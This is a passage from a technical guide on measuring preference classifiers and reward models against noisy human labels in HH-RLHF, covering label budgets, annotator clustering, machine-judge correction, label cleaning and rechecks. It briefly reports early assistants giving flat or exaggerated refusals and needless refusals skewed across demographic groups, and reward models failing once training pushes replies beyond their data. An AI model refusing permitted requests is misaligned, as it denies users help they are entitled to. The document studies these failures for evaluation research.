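2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match those answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
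4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. If an annotator with 90% accuracy picks reply A and two with 60% accuracy pick reply B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The full model also gives each annotator a separate error rate for each answer, which would reveal someone who tends to pick the first reply.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that, given this answer, annotators make mistakes independently. It also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, and that annotators are right more often than not. Without this last assumption, reversing every answer would fit the data equally well.

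Preference data can violate all of these. In the headache example, 60% of users prefer the reply without the warning. The model would treat the 40% who take blood pressure medicine as inaccurate annotators and give their choices less weight. For this reason, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) separates recovering a hidden true label from estimating how people's answers are distributed. The model can't be used on HH-RLHF anyway, because that dataset has only one label per pair.

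### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer with money for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once, or 1,000 pairs three times and take the majority vote. If annotators are right 75.5% of the time, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time, and the expected gap between two classifiers grows by a factor of 1.37.

By the formula for the number of pairs, that improvement has the same effect as collecting 1.37², or about 1.9, times as many pairs, but it requires three labels per pair instead of one. The comparison that needed 3,600 pairs with one label each would need only about 1,900 pairs with three labels each, but the total number of labels would rise from 3,600 to about 5,800.

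Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per pair is a better way to tell which of two classifiers is more accurate than collecting several labels for fewer pairs. For small budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities in nearly five billion configurations and found no exception. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many.

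Other studies support collecting more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible on the same budget. But in its simulations each model also gives many varying responses per item, so increasing the number of responses steadies both the models' results and the human reference. For a classifier that always gives the same reply the same score, more labels steady only the human reference. More labels per pair are still necessary if the target is the distribution of people's choices.

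The theorem also assumes that finding pairs takes no work, which matters when few of them are relevant. If only 5% of pairs contrast in honesty, somebody has to screen about 20 to find one. If screening a pair takes as much work as labelling it, a relevant pair takes 21 units of work with one label and 23 with three. When annotators are right 75.5% of the time, a pair with three labels is as informative as 1.9 pairs with one label each, so labelling each pair three times reduces the total work by about 40%. At that accuracy, three labels are better than one whenever finding a pair takes more work than about 1.3 labels.

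Mistakes that annotators share create another exception. Suppose two classifiers rank 30% of pairs differently, and the better one is right on 17.5% of all pairs and the worse one on 12.5%. The better classifier rejects broken links that annotators often like, so the labels are right 70% of the time on the pairs it wins and 80% of the time on the pairs the worse classifier wins. The better classifier's expected lead on the test is then 0.4 × 17.5 − 0.6 × 12.5, or −0.5 points. A larger test with one label per pair would make the worse classifier more likely to score higher. Taking the majority of five labels per pair would put the better classifier 0.7 points ahead, but if most annotators liked the broken links, voting would make the problem worse.

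Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where the developer wants a classifier's exact accuracy instead of a ranking, because the developer can't estimate the label error rate e from single labels. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to check the instructions and the annotators, and then collecting one label per item for the main test. For a preference dataset, this could mean labelling 3,000 pairs once and a random 300 of them two more times.

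### Pairs labelled by the same few people

All of these margins treat the pairs as independent, but about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the HH-RLHF data at one stage. If one of them has unusual taste, a classifier will lose points on hundreds of pairs for the same reason. Let k be the number of pairs per person and ρ the correlation between the classifier's results on two pairs labelled by the same person. The test set is then worth about:

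effective pairs = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose 20 people labelled all 8,000 test pairs, 400 each, and ρ is only 0.01, which means the classifier's accuracy typically varies by about five points from one person to another. The 8,000 pairs then give about as much information as 1,600 independent ones, and the margin of error at 62% accuracy grows from 1.1 points to 2.4. More labels from the same people would hardly help, since the effective number of pairs could never exceed 2,000. The larger margin applies if the developer wants to predict other people's choices, but the original one is fine for predicting only those 20 people's.

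In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used datasets that record who gave each rating to simulate comparisons between a model that answers as the human raters do and one with 30% of its answers randomly changed. In one toxicity dataset, the same raters labelled each batch of 20 comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. The fivefold increase is approximate, because the only number of ratings tested between those two was 1,000.

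Resampling whole groups of raters can correct for dependence among their labels, but it requires an identifier for each rater. The public HH-RLHF preference files contain only the text of the chosen and rejected conversations, so nobody outside Anthropic can apply this correction to them. Outside developers can still partly correct for dependence among comparisons from the same conversation. These comparisons begin with the same text, so a developer can group them by their opening messages and resample whole conversations when calculating the margin of error. With four comparisons per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 among them, 8,000 pairs give about as much precision as 6,200 independent pairs.

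### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but its choices may differ systematically from people's. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure that difference and subtract it.

For each pair, let H be 1 if the classifier ranks the replies as a person did and 0 otherwise, and let M be the same for a machine judge. The judge labels N pairs, and people label a random n from the same source, which the judge labels too. The estimate of the classifier's accuracy against human choices is:

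estimate = average of H over n pairs + λ × (average of M over N pairs − average of M over n pairs)

Suppose the classifier matches the judge on 65% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, it matches the judge on 66% and people on 62%. With λ = 1, the estimated agreement with people is 62 + (65 − 66), or 61%. The judge's labels correct for the 400 pairs being slightly easier than average for the classifier.

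The bracketed term averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. The margin is 4.8 points with the 400 human labels alone, and how much it shrinks depends on how often the judge agrees with people.

| Judge's agreement with people | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 75% | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
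| 63% | 6.0 points | 4.7 points |

If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, adding its labels to 400 human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from nearly 1,000 human labels. If it agrees only 63% of the time, its labels add almost nothing, and giving them full weight makes the estimate worse. HH-RLHF is closer to the 63% case. Qwen 3 14B's written judgements matched only 47.2% of its labels, so the best weight (λ) for that judge's labels would be close to zero.

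Extra machine labels can't make up for this. In the middle row, increasing them from 10,000 to a million would leave the margin at 4.2 points. A more informative judge would help, and so might using its probabilities instead of its verdicts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that probabilities improved a related kind of estimate on three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 texts, each with only 100 to 450 human-labelled texts. None of these methods corrects mistakes that the annotators share.

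The same formula works for training if average losses take the place of the scores. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the unbiased version then has a floor: its random error can't fall below S/n, where S is the variation in the human training signal that the machine labels can't predict. Their method goes below the floor by accepting some bias. It gives the human correction a weight a, and with unlimited machine labels the best value is:

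a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the machine labels' bias. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. The method adjusts the weight during training, because nobody knows B and S in advance.

Frankel and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, holding out 2,000. They treated 1% of the remaining labels, about 780, as human and randomly reversed 20% of the others to imitate a machine judge. The resulting reward model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for training on the human labels alone.

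Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to overcome, so the results with real reward models as judges are more useful. With 5% of labels treated as human, the method scored 76% with a judge that agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the unbiased method. It scored 78% with a judge that agreed only 74% of the time. Even an untrained judge that agreed with people half the time appeared to raise accuracy from 66% to 71%. That judge's outputs contain no information about preferences, so part of the gain probably comes from something else, such as steadier training. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

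The bias is acceptable in training because the developer can check the finished model against held-out human labels. There is no similar check on a test's result, so the test should use the unbiased version.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also save money by choosing which pairs people label. Comparing two classifiers on pair accuracy only requires labels for the pairs they rank differently. In the earlier example that was 30% of pairs, so the developer would need about 1,100 labels instead of 3,600. The result shows which classifier is better and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

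Choosing which pairs to label helps much less when estimating one classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier is confident about half the pairs and matches annotators on 80% of those and 52% of the rest, or 66% overall. A developer who labels 100 confident pairs and 300 uncertain ones must weight the two halves equally, because the raw average would be 59% instead of 66%. Even the best split of 400 labels only reduces the margin of error from 4.6 points, for a random sample, to 4.4. Noisy labels make results unpredictable in both halves, so the developer can safely skip few pairs.

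Comparing classifiers' confidence scores can require labels on most of the data. If a classifier passes uncertain cases to a person, its scores should be lowest where it makes mistakes. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that two classifiers with identical predictions can still differ in where their scores are lowest, so a tester can't skip the items on which they agree. With image classifiers, identifying the best confidence score with certainty took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Allowing a very small error reduced this to between 50% and 67%. Certainty about a fixed set of items is a stricter standard than 95% confidence, so a developer who accepts some risk could stop earlier.

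### Training, selecting and testing on the same labels

With only a few hundred labels, a developer may use the same pairs to choose a classifier and to test it, which inflates its score even if it wasn't trained on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 probes that have learned nothing, each from a different layer or with different settings, and tests them all on the same 100 pairs. Each should score about 50%, but if their results are independent, the best will score about 59% on average. With 500 pairs, it will score about 54%. Real probes' results are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the usual margin of error doesn't account for choosing the best of several scores.

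Test data that leaks into training can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Dorner and Hardt note that if the worse classifier trained on part of the test set, it may have learned that set's label errors, in which case adding test pairs makes it more likely to score higher than the better one.

Cross-validation makes better use of 300 labelled pairs than a single split. The developer divides them into five groups, keeping each conversation in one group, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has been tested once. At 62% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 9.5 for a test set of 100. The 5.5-point margin is slightly too narrow because the five classifiers share most of their training data. In each round, the developer has to choose layers and settings using only the four training groups. Human labels used to correct a machine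 judge must also come from pairs that neither the classifier nor the judge has trained on.

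## When the classifier and the recorded choice conflict

A classifier that scores 62% on 1,000 pairs conflicts with the annotator on 380 of them. Each conflict may be the classifier's error, the annotator's error, or neither.

When the classifier and the recorded choice disagree about a pair, the developer can put two questions to people who haven't seen either verdict. For an honesty classifier tested on helpfulness comparisons, the questions would be which reply is more helpful and then which is more honest. This is better than rereading the pair with both verdicts in view, which rarely settles the disagreement because a reader can usually find a reason for either.

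| More helpful reply, according to reviewers | More honest reply, according to reviewers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's choice | The annotator's choice | The classifier is wrong |
| The classifier's choice | The classifier's choice | The recorded choice is wrong |
| The annotator's choice | The classifier's choice | Both are right about different questions |
| The classifier's choice | The annotator's choice | Both are wrong about their own question |

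If the reviewers themselves split on helpfulness, the pair is close or divisive, and the annotator may not have made a mistake at all.

### Two models against the annotators

Asking new people is expensive, so researchers often use another model's judgements instead. In 2024, Revel and colleagues studied conflicts between the human choices in HH-RLHF and the scores of an open reward model with 435 million parameters. The model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs, even though it had been trained on this dataset. They compared this model with an earlier version that hadn't been, and checked which reply GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured.

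| Reward model before training on HH-RLHF | Reward model after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the annotator | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |

The percentages in the last column must refer to only some of the pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one reply in only 27% of all pairs, and 86% of the top row alone would be 41% of the dataset. If the pairs with a preference are spread evenly over the four rows, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the reward model in about 62% of the conflicts where they favoured one reply.

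How strongly this counts against the annotators depends on whether the two models make independent mistakes. If they do, the accuracies estimated from how often the three labellers agree are about 80% for the annotators, 84% for GPT-4 Turbo and 90% for the reward model. The recorded choice would then be wrong in about two thirds of the conflicts.

Now suppose the annotators never made a mistake. Then the reward model is wrong on 26% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo is wrong on 30%, and both are wrong on 16%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 8%. The same table therefore fits either a dataset full of label errors or a dataset with none, judged by two models that share mistakes about twice as often as they would by chance.

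*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. This figure doesn't carry over directly to pairs of replies, because the questions had several possible wrong answers and a pair has only one, but it is a good reason not to assume that different models' errors are independent.

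Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. They also warn that using language models to assess the alignment of language models can become circular.

Some conflicts arise because the rule that turned GPT-4 Turbo's labels into a choice put helpfulness first, while annotators in the harmlessness part judged only harm. If one reply explains how to rob a bank and the other refuses, an annotator should pick the refusal. The rule picks the explanation if GPT-4 Turbo labelled only that reply helpful, so the two choices can differ without a mistake by the annotator or GPT-4 Turbo.

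A rewriting test gave more direct evidence of mistakes by the reward model. The researchers had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and concentrated on texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When a chosen reply became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected reply rose by about 12%. Changes in eloquence or coherence had no detectable effect. A verdict that depends on a cheerful tone is a classifier error, whatever the annotator did. Developers can run this test without collecting new human labels.

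### An audit of the replies that annotators chose

Reading the replies shows how often annotators had a good option to choose. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF to develop three categories, then labelled a random 10% of its 42,000 chosen replies themselves.

| Category | Meaning | Share of chosen replies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The assistant refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
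| Unhelpful | The assistant fails to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The assistant answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

With about 4,200 replies, the sampling error is at most 1.5 points, which matters less than the denominator. The audit's 12% covers only the chosen replies in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, about a quarter of the dataset. The harmful replies make up about 11% of all chosen replies in the dataset.

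The researchers conclude that in the harmful cases annotators had to choose between a harmful reply and a less harmful one. That is probably true of most of these cases, but the audit labelled only the chosen replies. If an annotator picked the worse reply by mistake, the rejected one may have been acceptable. Labelling both replies would distinguish forced choices from mistakes.

These categories explain many conflicts in which neither the classifier nor the annotator is wrong. Suppose the chosen reply is a string of punctuation and the rejected one gives working instructions for a theft. A harmlessness classifier should agree with the annotator, a coherence classifier should disagree, and an outcome classifier that judges overall acceptability should reject both replies. On this part of the data, a yes-or-no classifier that perfectly reproduced the auditors' "acceptable" label would have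 a pair accuracy of at most 55.9%, even if it approved none of the rejected replies.

Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. GPT-4 Turbo labelled about 6% of all chosen replies in HH-RLHF as not harmless, roughly half the share the audit implies, so it must have disagreed with the auditors on about half or more of the replies they judged harmful. The auditors looked for a refusal to engage with an adversarial request, which is a stricter test than whether a reply would harm anyone. Some of the requests were not actually adversarial. One crowdworker asked whether time flows only forwards, and another asked what the assistant would write while eating alphabet soup.

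The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "American" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. This pattern could mislead a classifier. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the dataset, some of the models' needless refusals fell unevenly across demographic groups. If a classifier's conflicts with annotators cluster on prompts that name a religion, the developer can replace that word with another and check whether the classifier's output changes.

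### What a map of values can and can't validate

Conflicts are easier to sort by subject when each conversation is labelled with the value at stake. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) produced such labels for three datasets. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on human values, kept 120 of more than 2,300, and grouped the values discussed into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. On 200 texts that all five labelled, agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

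The researchers used these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The classifier reached about 80% accuracy. They ran it on 338,704 texts from HH-RLHF, 19,578 from OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and 52,002 from a dataset of GPT-4's replies to instructions. Information seeking accounted for about 32% of the HH-RLHF texts and knowledge for about 34%. Justice and rights accounted for less than 2% of the texts in every dataset.

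People then checked 500 of the classifier's results and found 84% of them correct, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the sample was random. This supports the claim that the classifier usually names the right category. It is weak evidence about the rare categories, because 500 random texts from HH-RLHF would include only about nine that the classifier had assigned to justice and rights. On the researchers' test data, the classifier's F1 score was only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being.

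A classifier can label 84% of texts correctly and still misestimate how common each category is. Information seeking made up 37.0% of the hand-labelled texts, but the classifier found it in 31.7% of chosen replies across HH-RLHF. For justice and rights, the figures were 3.1% and 1.8%. If the hand-labelled texts were a random sample, these gaps are too large to be chance, so the classifier undercounts both categories.

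The check also does not validate any annotator's choice, because a category records which value a conversation involves, not whether the reply respects it. In one text, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply goes along with the idea. Filing this text under civility and tolerance is correct by the scheme's rules, even though the reply is bad.

The classifier found almost the same mix of values in chosen and rejected texts. Knowledge accounted for 33.8% of chosen texts and 33.7% of rejected ones, and justice for 1.8% of each. Values may still have influenced the annotators. The mixes could be similar because the two texts in a pair share a conversation and usually a subject, and because the classifier read at most 128 tokens and so may have missed the final reply in many longer conversations. Obi and colleagues' categories can show a developer which subjects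 produce the most conflicts, but not which side is right.

### Finding suspect labels with a committee

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF with a committee of eight reward models, all near the top of RewardBench. They sorted the pairs into four levels of agreement by how many of the models preferred the chosen reply.

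| Models that agree with the annotator | Harmlessness part | Helpfulness part | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

In one pair that all eight models ranked against the annotator, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys. That choice is hard to defend. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because reward models often share training data. Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback as a typical source.

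The researchers also asked three people to label 40 pairs from each level, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Recorded choices with more support from the committee tended to get more support from these reviewers. The reviewers' explanations also showed why labels were unreliable. The table covers three groups of pairs: those where the reviewers and all eight models rejected the recorded choice, those the reviewers called "both bad", and those on which the reviewers disagreed with each other.

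| Source of unreliability | Opposed by all models and reviewers | Both replies bad | Reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The table shows that 64% of the examined cases with no committee support were clear annotator mistakes. The paper incorrectly describes this figure as the share of all annotator mistakes that fall in this group. The researchers examined only cases in which the reviewers had already rejected the recorded choice, so the share of mistakes among all pairs with no committee support must be lower, unless the reviewers rejected the recorded choice in every pair.

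Yeh and colleagues nonetheless reversed every label in that group. They also removed the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, because reviewers often called both replies bad, and kept the rest. The cleaned dataset is called HH-Clean. Keeping pairs that divide people was sensible because removing them would have erased real differences in taste. Reversing the whole group probably also reversed some choices that were matters of taste or had no good answer.

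### Confident learning and the 39% estimate

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no outside committee. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts so that the classifier never predicts a label it trained on.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the classifier gives to that label on the examples that carry it.
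3. Flag an example if its probability for a *different* label is above that label's average.

If the classifier gives rejected replies an average rejection probability of 0.56, the method flags a chosen reply that gets 0.60.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran software for this method on five datasets. It flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, where people scored replies individually. The HH-RLHF figure is much higher than the 7% of recorded choices that Yeh and colleagues' whole committee opposed.

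The reason seems to be that the software treated each HH-RLHF reply as a separate example labelled good or bad, since its count of 321,600 examples is exactly twice the number of pairs. Kirin's probe misclassified about 45% of single replies in HH-RLHF, even though its scores ranked 61% of pairs correctly. When a classifier is that weak, its average probabilities are close to one half, and the method flags many examples just because the classifier can't predict them. The 39% therefore reflects both annotator mistakes and how poorly good-or-bad labels fit comparison data.

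Both approaches can miss consistent mistakes. Pan and colleagues' own method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and drops the examples that fit worst. They acknowledge that it may fail when wrong labels follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. For example, if most annotators liked replies with broken links, the labels from the few who checked the links and chose differently would look wrong.

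### How cleaning can raise a score by itself

Suppose a classifier matches the recorded choice in 620 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer drops 100 of the 380 conflicts as mislabelled. The score rises from 62% to 68.9% (620 of 900). Reversing those 100 labels instead would raise it to 72% (720 of 1,000). The classifier hasn't changed in either case. For a coin toss that matched 500 of 1,000 pairs, dropping 100 conflicts would raise the score to 55.6%, and reversing them would raise it to 60%.

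Using another model to choose which pairs to drop reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the other model's choices are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the classifier will match the annotators on about 62 of the 100 dropped pairs, and its score will stay at 62%. If it matches them on only 38, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the reward model's conflicts, its score will rise to 64.7%. Some of that rise may come from removing real label errors and some from removing pairs that both models get wrong, but the developer can't tell from the score how much comes from each.

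Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original data reached 72% accuracy on its test set, while one trained on the cleaned version, HH-Clean, reached 83% on its own test set. If the second test set was cleaned in the same way, as the wording suggests, most of the gain could come from changes to the test set. Cleaning reverses about 7% of all labels and removes about 8% of pairs. A model that was wrong on all the reversed pairs and right on half of the removed ones would go from 72% to about 82% without any new training.

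Other evidence for HH-Clean avoids this problem because it doesn't use the cleaned labels to score the models. GPT-4o compared how models trained on the two versions replied to 100 prompts, and the model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time. However, that figure includes ties, and GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of replies as the committee. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, also judges them by the models trained on the cleaned data, because no ground truth exists for preference labels. It recommends building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

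Cleaning the training data is much easier to justify if the test data are left unchanged. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models side by side, and each selects the pairs the other learns from, because a model that filters its own training data tends to confirm its own mistakes. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.4% on HH-RLHF and from 66.5% to 77.6% on RewardBench. The method filters only the training pairs, so it couldn't raise the scores by discarding difficult test pairs.

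### Relabelling disputed and undisputed pairs

Having people recheck only the conflicts also inflates the classifier's score. Suppose 24.5% of the recorded choices are wrong, the annotators' mistakes are independent of the classifier's, and careful reviewers always find the better reply. Suppose also that the classifier and the annotator agree on 620 of 1,000 pairs.

| | Pairs | Recorded choice is wrong | Classifier is right |
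|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and annotator match | 620 | 65 | 555 |
| Classifier and annotator conflict | 380 | 180 | 180 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 245 | 735 |

The classifier's true accuracy is 73.5%. If reviewers correct labels only where the classifier and the annotator conflict, 180 more of the classifier's choices count as correct and its measured accuracy reaches 80%. This is too high because the reviewers miss the 65 pairs where both made the same mistake. The same procedure would raise a coin toss from 50% to about 62%. Correcting the matches as well would bring the coin toss back to 50%.

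Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an established one. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test on samples where two tests for respiratory infections disagreed. The third test supported the new test in 55 of 86 disputed results. The researchers still didn't reclassify any result, because they had used the third test only on disputed samples and it had limitations. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reported further tests on disputed samples but left its accuracy figures unchanged.

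For a preference dataset, a sound recheck needs a random sample of both kinds of pair:

1. Draw, for example, 200 conflicts and 200 matches at random, and mix them.
2. Hide the recorded choice, the classifier's scores and the group each pair came from. Show the two replies in random order.
3. Ask several reviewers the annotators' original question, then the question the classifier is meant to answer. Let them say that both replies are acceptable or that neither is.
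4. Weight the results by how common matches and conflicts are in the full test set.

If M is the share of pairs that match, the estimate is:

accuracy = M × (share of sampled matches that reviewers confirm) + (1 − M) × (share of sampled conflicts in which reviewers side with the classifier)

In the example, reviewers would confirm about 89.5% of the matches and side with the classifier in 47.4% of the conflicts. The estimate is 0.62 × 0.895 + 0.38 × 0.474, or 73.5%, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points for 400 pairs. Applying the same formula to the answers about honesty would estimate how well an honesty classifier judges honesty. Pairs in which reviewers see no difference count as one half, as ties do elsewhere.

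Yeh and colleagues' review came close to this design because it sampled pairs at every level of committee agreement. But it had only 40 pairs per level, which gives margins of error of up to 15 points. Two of its answer options were also named "chosen is better" and "rejected is better". If reviewers saw those names next to the replies, they knew which reply the first annotator had picked.

Even with the earlier verdicts hidden, reviewers who can't check a link or a medical claim may repeat the crowdworkers' mistakes, and the recheck would then confirm those mistakes. When judging a pair depends on facts, the developer needs reviewers with the time and expertise to check them, whether the classifier and the recorded choice match or conflict.

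## Whether a good score shows that the classifier is fit for use

A careful recheck can show how often a classifier picks the better reply in a set of test pairs. Developers usually want to know whether they can rely on it for a particular job, such as training an assistant or blocking harmful replies. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes several assumptions:

1. The classifier agrees with the choices in a preference dataset much more often than chance.
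2. Those choices track the value that the classifier should detect.
3. The test pairs resemble the replies that the classifier will score in use.
4. Average accuracy is what matters, and not which pairs the classifier gets wrong or how far apart its scores are.
5. The classifier stays accurate when a training process searches for replies that it scores highly.
6. Therefore, the developer can rely on the classifier.

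A pair test establishes only the first assumption. The others need separate evidence, and researchers have found cases where each one fails.

### Honesty failures behind an 86% score

Anthropic's 2022 reward model scored 86% on the separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the three errors it made with high confidence all concerned honesty. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify an honest reply.

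The labels may have caused this failure. Anthropic didn't expect crowdworkers to check many facts, so they would often have preferred a thorough reply with a hidden mistake. Bai and colleagues suggest another cause. The reward model had trained only on text from language models, but Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer about US elections by hand, so it may have been unlike the training data. To separate the two explanations, a developer could collect model-written pairs, each with a confident false answer and an admission of ignorance, and have fact-checkers label them. If the reward model fails on those pairs too, unfamiliar text isn't the main cause.

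The crowdworkers' choices contain some information about honesty. Large assistants trained with the reward model did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The choices also contain some information about harm that applies beyond Anthropic's own data, since the reward model gave lower scores to replies that people had labelled harmful in a separate collection of adversarial conversations. But Bai and colleagues expected other methods to work better than human feedback for honesty, because many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement.

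A good score on one value doesn't show that a classifier will do well on another. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

### Replies that the test set lacks

The choice of test replies can reverse a ranking of reward models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for an assistant based on the language model Pythia 2.8B. Some of the training pairs contained the assistant's own replies, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies from other models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the pairs in place of human judges.

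| Share of training prompts with the assistant's own replies | Accuracy on the assistant's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the bottom row, which is the least accurate on the replies it would score in use. Testing only on HH-RLHF carries the same risk, because none of its replies come from today's assistants.

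Anthropic had a related problem with its harmlessness data. Early assistants gave the same exaggerated response to almost any sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to their data collection, which continued red-teaming conversations from the more harmful reply. As a result, the data rarely showed an assistant explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it, and an assistant could earn a very high score with a flat refusal.

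A reward model can therefore score well on the harmlessness pairs even if it can't distinguish a curt refusal from a thoughtful one. As the assistant's training continued, its replies to red-teaming prompts scored at the top of the range found in the data, where the reward model had few training examples. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

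### Why a perfectly accurate classifier can teach slowly

Pair accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distance between them. The assistant writes replies, and training makes a reply more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt. In the simplest mathematical model, the push on each reply is:

push = probability of the reply × (its score − the average score)

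Suppose an assistant answers the ibuprofen question with the warning half the time and the false reassurance half the time. One classifier scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, and both give an average score of 0.5. The push towards the warning is its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the first classifier and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the second. The assistant therefore initially learns 40 times faster from the second.

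Multiplying the first classifier's scores by 40 would solve the problem here. Rescaling helps less if a classifier gives widely different scores to replies that the assistant rarely writes, such as gibberish, but similar scores to the likely replies. A factor large enough to separate the likely replies would exaggerate every other difference too.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores on the assistant's own replies. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make improvement arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can make it fast if it scores a single good reply much higher than all the others. These constructions are extreme, so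 they show that accuracy isn't sufficient, but not that accurate reward models tend to be bad for training.

To test this in practice, the researchers compressed ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. ArmoRM's original scores defined success, so the compressed scores were 100% accurate, but their variance was only 0.111. Pythia improved more slowly when trained with the compressed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training data, a learned reward model even worked better than ArmoRM's original scores. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

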